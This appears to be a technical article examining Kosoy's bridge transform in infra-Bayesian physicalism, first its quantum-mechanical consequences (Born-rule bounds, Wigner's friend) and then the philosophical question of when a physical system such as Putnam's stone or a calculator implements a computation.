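If the copy that saw 0 doesn't exist, α contains ba or bb. Neither is compatible with "yes", so such manifest sets can have weight only on "no". Under the policy aa, "no" has probability 1/3. The ultraprobability that the copy doesn't exist is therefore at most 1/3, compared with the Copenhagen probability of 1/2. Taking all measurements into account lowers it to 1 − √3/2, or about 0.134.

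With more than two actions, the gap may close. For k actions, the best measurement that rules out "yes" for every policy with a different response to 0 gives the limit (k − 1)/(2k − 1). This is 0.4 for three actions and about 0.47 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as k grows. The quantum work suggests, without proof, that the two interpretations agree in the limit of many actions.

### Two copies at once

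In the Copenhagen interpretation, the agent sees 0 or 1 but never both. If the bridge transform gave the same result, the event "at least one of the two copies doesn't exist" would have ultraprobability 1. A measurement with three possible results shows that the ultraprobability is less than 1. The measurement's three directions are the state that the policy aa produces, the vector (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, and the state that the policy bb produces.

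| Result | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Under the policy aa, the first result is certain. Both copies exist exactly when α = {aa}, so if one is missing, α contains ab, ba or bb. Given the first result, the constant reassignments limit the weight on manifest sets containing ab to 1/4, on those containing ba to 1/4, and on those containing bb to 0. The probability that a copy is missing is therefore at most 1/2, so an agent that follows aa must give a probability of at least 1/2 to the existence of both copies, one that saw 0 and one that saw 1.

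So the transform yields a kind of many-worlds interpretation, although it doesn't require every branch to exist. Whether there is one world or several depends on what we include in Φ. If a physical state contained only the tape, each record would fix the response to one observation, and the other copy could always be missing. The second copy becomes necessary because Φ also contains measurements on superpositions of an agent that saw 0 and an agent that saw 1. Nobody could carry these out on a human being, but excluding them would give the tape a special status, and the author considers the model's lack of privileged measurements an advantage. The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, which adds definite particle positions to quantum mechanics, does have privileged measurements.

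### Bounds from the Born rule

Theorem 4.19 limits how far the transform can depart from the Copenhagen odds. Let an event be any set of complete observation histories, let p be its Copenhagen probability under the agent's policy, and let U be the ultraprobability that no copy of the agent experiences a history in that set. If the agent has at least two actions, then

1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ U ≤ 1 − p.

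| Copenhagen probability p | Lowest possible U | Highest possible U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.859 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.564 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The upper limit comes from the tape alone, as in the example, and further measurements can only lower U. The qubit with two actions reaches the lower limit at p = 0.5.

To prove the lower limit, we need a contribution that gives enough weight to the absence of such copies. We compare the agent's policy with a second policy that differs from it only on histories in the event. The two policies produce states that share a component with probability 1 − p and differ completely in the rest. For any measurement, the outcome distributions of two such states are at most √(1 − (1 − p)²) = √(p(2 − p)) apart in total variation distance, so they overlap by at least 1 − √(p(2 − p)).

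We now scale each overlap down to that size and combine the measurements as if they were independent, which is valid only because Θ does not constrain their correlations. This gives a contribution whose odds for each measurement lie below those of both policies. Let α consist of the two policies, and let y be the agent's own. A reassignment either keeps the policy, changes it to the second one, or deletes the weight, and Θ allows the result in all three cases.

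The theorem is reassuring for an agent that keeps records. Suppose the agent observes 100 fair quantum coins, one after another. The probability of at least 80 heads is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the ultraprobability that no copy sees at least 80 heads is above 0.9999. The ultraprobability that no copy sees fewer than 80 heads is at most 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The agent can thus be almost certain that some copy sees fewer than 80 heads, and it needn't believe that any copy sees 80 or more. But it can't be confident that no copy does, so the agreement with the Born rule is one-sided.

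The theorem also holds for histories that stop early, but here the transform differs in another way from the Copenhagen interpretation, where the probability of a partial history equals the total probability of its possible continuations. Under the transform, the ultraprobability that a partial history has no copy can be lower than the ultraprobability that none of its continuations has a copy. A branch can therefore exist for a while and then, loosely speaking, disappear.

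### Wigner's friend

Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle in a sealed laboratory while Wigner waits outside. He then measures the whole laboratory, with the friend inside. *Wigner's friend as a rational agent* (2019) points out that the usual rule for updating the state after a measurement can be read as a rational agent revising her beliefs, and needn't describe a physical collapse. But here the rule leads the friend and Wigner to different predictions. Let the friend be the agent with the qubit, and suppose she always takes action a. For Wigner, the laboratory is in an equal superposition of 0a and 1a, and a suitable measurement is certain to find the sum of the two. A friend who believes that her observation collapsed the laboratory to 0a or 1a expects Wigner to find the sum or the difference with probability 1/2 each.

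The disagreement affects what she should do. Say she loses 0 if Wigner finds the sum, 10 if he finds the difference, and 1 if he finds that she took action b. If she believes in collapse, always taking a has an expected loss of 5, so she always takes b and loses 1. Under the transform, if she always takes a, Wigner's observation of the sum is certain to be instantiated, so this policy loses 0 and is the best one. This agrees with unitary quantum mechanics. Kosoy expects the beliefs of different agents to be consistent in all such cases, but concedes that nobody has fully formalized the claim.

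### Losses over a long run

For a single observation, the two interpretations can assign very different losses to the same policy. Suppose the agent with the qubit has a loss of 0 if it sees 0 and a loss of 1 if it sees 1. The Copenhagen expected loss is 0.5. Under the transform, only the best-off copy's loss counts, so the loss is 1 only if no copy saw 0, and the worst-case expected loss is about 0.134. In general, the loss under the transform is never higher than the Copenhagen loss. The author argues that the gap can persist over a long run if the first observation determines everything afterwards, as it does when the qubit never changes.

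The optimal losses do converge if every observation identifies the state of the environment completely and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Suppose the agent loses between 0 and 1 at each of T steps, and let L* be the lowest Copenhagen expected loss that any policy achieves. Under every policy, a total loss far below L* is very improbable, so by Theorem 4.19 the agent can't count on there being a copy with such a low loss. The estimates in the proof imply that the worst-case loss of any policy under the transform is at least L* minus a term that grows no faster than √(T log T). Per step, this term shrinks to zero as T grows. A policy that is optimal in the Copenhagen sense is therefore nearly optimal under the transform, and vice versa. If the environment consists of several parts with no way from one to another, the optimal policies still agree within each part,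 but the total losses may differ because the transform tends to give more weight to the branches with lower losses.

### Limits of the quantum model

The model sharply separates the agent from its environment, a separation that infra-Bayesian physicalism set out to remove. Its only programs are the agent's responses to histories, and its laws for how the state evolves refer directly to the agent's policy. The author regards these as simplifications. A fuller version, which nobody has worked out, would start from a physics in which no agent has a special place, and Γ would contain many other computations, such as a program for one digit of a quantum probability. The link between the policy and the physical world would then have to follow from an account of how the agent came to exist.

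Other restrictions are narrower. The agent can't choose what to observe, and its policy can't be random, although its actions may depend on a quantum coin in the environment. If the observations don't fully identify the environment's state, the agent faces a problem with infinitely many possible states, which the results about long runs don't cover. The author expects the approach to extend to relativistic physics, but the article doesn't extend it.

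The author also disclaims expertise in the interpretation of quantum mechanics and calls the underlying framework tentative. Kosoy has noted that the results need rechecking for the conservative transform, under which the intersection over all finite sets of measurements might no longer contain a full probability distribution.

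## Stones, calculators and recordings: when does a physical system run a computation?

We can also judge the bridge transform by how well it answers the older philosophical question of what separates a calculator from a stone. A good criterion can't simply list the objects we already call computers. Finding one is hard because the simplest criterion counts everything as a computer.

### How a stone could run every program

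Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988) that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti's *What is a physical realization*, 2017). An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, and a finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

David Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* His example is a stone between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Radiation from natural clocks constantly reaches the stone, so it is never in the same total state twice. The sets of states it passes through in each of the seven minutes, s₁ to s₇, therefore don't overlap. If a means "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b means "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the stone goes through a, b, a, b, a,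 b, a, matching the automaton's ABABABA. The same method works for any automaton, so the stone runs all of them.

If running the right program is enough to have a mind, as many people think, then this conclusion implies that stones have minds. Putnam concluded instead that a mind can't consist in running a program.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued similarly that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same formal structure as the program. He conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. His deeper objection was that nothing in physics is a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it that way. On his view, a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks, but a brain or a wall computes only relative to an observer.

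### Chalmers's reply, and how far counterfactuals go

Chalmers answers that a system must have the right causal structure to run a program, so that b would follow whenever the system was in a. Putnam's stone fails this test. Slightly different weather at 12:01 might have put it in a state other than b. And if the automaton also has states C and D that this run doesn't reach, nothing in the stone corresponds to them. Putnam has matched only a trace, the sequence of states in a single run.

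The repair is easy. Suppose the stone contains a clock (a part that reliably moves through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever somebody sets it, which could be a scratch on the surface). Chalmers shows that any such system satisfies all the conditionals for every automaton without inputs. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states stand for the automaton's actual run. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run that starts from some state the actual run missed, and so on until every state has a counterpart. The conditionals hold because the clock would have moved on as required whatever the dial's setting.

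Adding inputs only partly solves the problem, because a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 for every number with one that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Given a dial and an input record, the first machine counts as running the prime test.

Chalmers therefore switches to combinatorial-state automata, whose states have several components, like the cells of a cellular automaton. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the conditionals must hold for every combination of component states. Very few systems meet these requirements by accident. A fake implementation is still possible if each component stores the whole previous state, but with three components the system triples in size at every step, so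 after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. He thinks that a correct account should exclude even these enormous systems, but leaves open how. One suggestion is to require a uniform mechanism behind each transition.

Nearly thirty years later, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) still presents this account as a compelling response to the triviality arguments.

### Rival accounts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) calls Putnam's criterion the simple mapping account and describes its rivals as ways of restricting the mapping. Its example is a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through 0101, like a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input. On the counterfactual account, this isn't a computation, because a rock at temperature T in the evening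 might cool. It isn't one on the causal account either, because the sun causes the warming and T doesn't cause T+1.

The semantic account adds that only representations can be computational states. This excludes rocks, but it requires an explanation of what makes a state a representation, and computer science doesn't seem to need that notion. On the mechanistic account, a system computes if it is made of parts whose function is to process states according to a rule. A calculator that gives a wrong answer has therefore malfunctioned, whereas on the causal account it has merely computed some other function. Miłkowski, in *Beyond Formal Structure*, criticizes Chalmers from the mechanistic position, arguing that the abstract models of computability theory leave out part of the causal structure of physical computers.

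### Changing the arithmetic instead of the keys

Chalmers's conditionals vary the machine's situation and hold arithmetic fixed, as in "if somebody had pressed 7×8, the calculator would have shown 56." Kosoy and Appel instead vary the arithmetic and hold the situation fixed, as in "if 7×9 were 42, the calculator would have shown 42." To suppose this within a belief, we discard the contributions that give weight to any output other than 42 and look at which physical states remain. The conditional isn't a causal claim, because multiplication isn't an event that acts on a display.

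Four calculators show the difference. In each case somebody presses 7×9.

| Calculator | What it shows | What it would show if 7×9 were 42 | Is 7×9 realized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 63 | 42 | yes |
| Works for 7×9, with every other key dead | 63 | 42 | yes |
| Adds one to every answer | 64 | 43 | yes |
| Stuck on 63 | 63 | 63 | not necessarily |

The second calculator doesn't have the structure of a general multiplier, but the program only computes 7×9. The third malfunctions on the mechanistic account, but the transform doesn't distinguish malfunctions from correct operation, since the product can be inferred from 64 as well as from 63. The fourth shows the right answer by luck.

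### The stone

To apply the transform to Putnam's stone, let h be a program that outputs the automaton's state in the seventh minute, A or B, and suppose the agent leaves this output open. The correct output is A. If it were B, Putnam's recipe would put s₇ into b instead of a, but the stone would behave exactly as it does now. Every history of the stone is therefore compatible with both outputs, so h need not be realized. The conservative transform goes further and rules out that h is realized.

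Labeling the stone's states doesn't make the stone run the automaton. A fixed label for each state depends only on the stone, so by Proposition 2.11 adding it leaves the belief about programs unchanged. If we choose the labels to fit the automaton, they do depend on h, and a sheet of paper that lists them realizes h. But the paper then records the computation its author did to choose the labels, and the stone contributes only seven distinguishable states.

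The same reasoning excludes a stone with a clock and a dial, since neither the clock nor the dial would move differently if h had another output. It also excludes Chalmers's giant systems, except for whatever their visible outputs reveal, because they store only initial states and inputs. The transform therefore excludes some systems that Chalmers could exclude only by changing the kind of automaton, and others that he could not exclude at all.

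If the list of programs includes one that simulates the stone's physics, the stone's state varies with that program's output, so the program is realized. This is a mild form of pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring that a system computes just because a program can model it. Kosoy and Appel rely on that inference in their proposal, where an agent that values diamonds treats a possible history as real roughly when the world realizes the program that simulates it.

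### The film and the printed table

A calculator is an easy case because it has the same structure as the world that copies one output. A film of the calculator, played back in an empty room, has that structure too. If the agent believes that the film is accurate, each possible output of 7×9 corresponds to a different final frame, and 7×9 is certainly realized. The same is true of a printed multiplication table, although the page does no multiplying.

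Chalmers disagrees, remarking that a videotape of his life could go through the same states as he does without being a cognitive system. Painting over one frame of the tape would not change the next, whereas each state of a calculator produces the one after it.

He is surely right that, in ordinary speech, the projector isn't calculating. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because it depends on how much of the film's past is included in Φ. If Φ contains whole histories, the original calculation already realizes the program for 7×9 and the film adds nothing. If an animator drew the digits 63 without knowing the product, the film would show 63 even if 7×9 were 42, and the program may be unrealized. The film realizes the program by itself only when the hypothesis includes the match between the film and the answer but not the reason for it.

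The manifest set also doesn't specify where a computation happens. We can learn from it that the physical world fixes the product, but not whether the calculator, the film or the paper is responsible. We could describe the projector alone, but then we would be asking what its states reveal.

A more detailed Φ can restore the distinction between running and replaying, but only in some histories. Suppose that a cosmic ray occasionally flips a bit halfway through. The calculator continues from the flipped bit, so its later states depend on programs that compute the remaining steps from there, while the film just shows its next frame. In histories with a flip, the calculator therefore realizes programs that the film doesn't. In histories without one, the two have the same manifest sets, because an undisturbed run is compatible with any outputs for the programs that would have mattered only after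 a flip. An agent's responses to a lamp that never lit were unrealized for the same reason.

So what a machine would have done in other circumstances doesn't count, and some philosophers think it shouldn't. Chalmers reports a puzzle from Tim Maudlin (1989) about whether blocking a part of a conscious system that is idle at the time could remove the experience. Maudlin suggested it couldn't, which is awkward for an account that treats the blocked conditionals as part of the computation. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) starts from a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a limited time.

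The bridge transform falls between Bishop's and Chalmers's positions. Blocking a part that a run never uses doesn't affect whether the run realizes 7×9. This is because, even if 7×9 had a different value and the machine needed the blocked part to compute it, the machine would jam, which would still look different from showing 63. But matching a trace isn't enough, since Putnam's stone matches one without thereby realizing any computation.

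### Two algorithms with one answer

One program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both output 5,050. If the hypothesis includes the fact that their outputs are equal, a machine that uses the formula realizes both programs, by the earlier result on programs whose outputs depend on others. On Chalmers's account, the machine runs the adding algorithm only if its parts also go through the additions.

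| Object | Chalmers's account | Bridge transform | Everyday judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | runs no complex automaton | the program may be unrealized | agrees with both |
| Calculator | runs the automaton whose structure it has | the program is realized | agrees with both |
| Faithful film or table | doesn't run the program | the program is realized | agrees with Chalmers |
| Machine that uses the formula | runs only the formula | both programs are realized | agrees with Chalmers |

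I think the pattern arises because people usually mean a process when they talk about running a program, while the transform's manifest set is about which mathematical facts the physical world reveals. If we ask whether anything in the world depends on the sum of the first hundred numbers, the film, the table and the formula all count, and intuition no longer favors Chalmers.

This is close to one of the notions of information in the encyclopedia article, on which a signal carries information if it reliably correlates with its source, as smoke does with fire. According to the article, this notion is implausible as an account of computation, because an arithmetical calculation doesn't seem to carry information of this kind. The product of two given numbers can't vary, so nothing can correlate with it. Kosoy and Appel supply the variation with a set of computational universes, most of them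 false, in which the product can take different values.

### Is the mapping hidden in the joint belief?

The transform takes Θ as input, and Θ already contains the link between the display and the product. A skeptic can say that this only moves Putnam's arbitrary mapping from the definition into the input. The formalism allows a hypothesis on which the stone's temperature is odd exactly when the last binary digit of 7×9 is 1, and on that hypothesis the stone does realize p, the program that outputs this digit.

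In a published exchange, Filan raised a version of this objection by asking Kosoy whether somebody has to specify which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy answered that the prior leaves such links open and the agent learns them from evidence.

Her reply doesn't explain why the evidence should favor calculators over stones, when we can always find labels afterward that make the stone fit. This explanation is mine, and it uses the simplicity prior she recommends. Suppose the agent can check products on a trusted computer and compare their last binary digits with an object's behavior. If the object has nothing to do with arithmetic and 0 and 1 are equally likely, it matches k products with probability 1/2ᵏ.

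- **The stone.** Labels chosen afterwards to match k digits need about k extra bits of description, so the prior lowers the weight of the hypothesis by a factor of 2ᵏ. The perfect match raises it by the same factor, and the hypothesis never gains on its rival.
- **The calculator.** The rule that the display shows the product has a fixed length, say 30 bits. After 100 products, the match has raised its weight by 2¹⁰⁰ and the prior has lowered it by 2³⁰, which leaves a factor of 2⁷⁰ in its favor.

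A short rule covering all products then implies the link for each one. The rule resembles the uniform mechanism that Chalmers wanted, but it concerns the description rather than the causes.

A link can also come from a proof. Suppose a hypothesis contains only the laws for the calculator's transistors, and let g be the program that simulates these laws and reads the last binary digit off the simulated display. The laws make the last binary digit on the real display match g's output. An engineer can prove from the circuit's design that g always agrees with p, and once the hypothesis includes this fact, the display realizes both g and p.

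For Putnam's stone, the counterpart to g is a program that simulates the stone and applies the labels. If the labels fit, its output equals p's, and this equality is as true as the one the engineer proves. But the engineer's proof covers every pair of factors without working out any product, whereas nobody can be sure that the labels fit without first working out p. Anyone who has worked out p has a record of it in their brain, so p is realized whatever the stone does.

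The objection is still partly right, because the length of a description depends on the language, and in a sufficiently contrived language the stone's labels are short. The transform starts from a given view of how physics and mathematics are connected and works out which programs are realized on that view, so it isn't a complete account of implementation. Most of the philosophical dispute is about which view to start from, and that depends on the prior.

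### Does it make sense to suppose that 7×9 is 42?

On the usual possible-worlds analysis of counterfactuals, a conditional with an impossible antecedent is trivially true. "If 7×9 were 42, the calculator would show 42" and "if 7×9 were 42, the calculator would show 17" are then both true, so a criterion that rests on such conditionals would rule nothing out. Filan raised the subject of logical counterfactuals with Kosoy but didn't press it as an objection.

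Her answer is that Knightian uncertainty gives the supposition a meaning. An agent that hasn't multiplied 7 by 9 can suppose the product is 42 by narrowing its own belief, without imagining a world where arithmetic is different or deciding which transistor would have misbehaved there. If that belief pairs an output of 42 with a display of 42 and not with a display of 17, the agent correctly accepts "if the product were 42, the calculator would show 42" and rejects "if the product were 42, the calculator would show 17".

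This works for somebody who doesn't know the answer. Anyone who does has to set that knowledge aside, and they could forget only that 7×9 is 63, or also that 9×7 is 63. A calculator that displays 9×7 also realizes 7×9 if the hypothesis keeps the rule that the order of factors doesn't matter, but it may not if the hypothesis drops that rule. I know of no published answer to this. The best available reply is that the agent's starting belief settles how much arithmetic to hold fixed, which brings back the earlier worry that manifest facts depend on who is asking.

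In an online discussion, another researcher told Kosoy that he saw how the formalism gives consistent answers, but not why he should believe that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs as well as a physical state. She replied that she judges a philosophical claim by whether it supports an elegant mathematical theory, whether that theory meets reasonable requirements and fits with other theories we trust, and whether we can prove that no theory could meet the requirements it fails. Her answer gives a reason to take the formalism seriously, but it doesn't answer his question about what the assignment is.

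Part of the answer requires no exotic metaphysics. The correct computational universe is the list of programs' true outputs, which anyone who accepts arithmetic already accepts. The false universes describe possibilities that an agent hasn't yet ruled out.

### Is output too coarse a way to tell programs apart?

Chalmers describes two machines that always output 0, though one tests for primes and the other does nothing. Since they behave identically, output may not be enough to tell which computation a system runs. He aimed the example at simple automata, but it also applies to the transform, which distinguishes programs only by their outputs. If every hypothesis includes the fact that both machines' programs output 0, both programs are realized everywhere, even in a stone's world.

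The natural reply, which I haven't found in print, is to add the intermediate results to the list as separate programs, such as one that computes whether a number n is prime. The laborious machine's memory varies with that program's output, so a Φ that describes the memory realizes the program, but the lazy machine's memory doesn't vary with it, so the program may be unrealized there.

We can distinguish the two ways of summing the numbers from 1 to 100 in a similar way, by including a program that outputs the running total after 50 additions, which is 1,275, and leaving its relation to the final sum open. A machine that does the additions realizes this program, but one that uses the formula need not. For one of Chalmers's combinatorial automata with n components and T steps, n × T such programs would cover every component at every step.

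This still won't separate every pair of algorithms. Two machines that produce the same intermediate results in different places, or in a different order, can have the same manifest set. For Chalmers the places matter, and he admits that his rule of one region per component is awkward for computers with virtual memory, where a value can move around. The transform avoids that difficulty, but it can't capture differences in how two machines organize the same work. A printout of all the intermediate results would also realize every program on the longer list, so the list doesn't distinguish a run from a recording either.

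### Exact copies

A thousand calculators showing 63 have the same manifest set as one. In her published defense of this, a reply to Filan, Kosoy says that the number of copies has no clear definition. In an online discussion, she also allowed that copies can matter indirectly, if they are parts of a larger computation. For example, two copies of a program that exchange messages belong to a computation that neither carries out alone.

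This consequence is hard to accept when the program is a person's experience. Since the agent's loss depends only on program outputs and manifest sets, no loss function can make it prefer one exact copy of a painful experience to a million. Copies of a person rarely stay exact, however. Once two of them see different things, they are running the same code on different inputs, and the transform treats these as different programs. The objection therefore applies only to copies with identical histories, but it still stands for anyone who thinks a million identical sufferings are worse than one.

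Accounts that locate computations in objects have trouble counting minds. One system can implement several automata at once, and Chalmers accepts that a single computer running two suitable programs would have two minds. He suggests ascribing a mind to a system paired with an automaton instead of to the system alone. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, considers whether any theory of implementation avoids such cases. He has argued elsewhere that they undermine the idea that running the right computation is sufficient for a mind. Under the transform, one object can realize many programs and many objects can realize the same program, but this raises no question about how many minds are in a place, because the theory doesn't assign such a number. That suits an agent looking for its own code, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to count minds.
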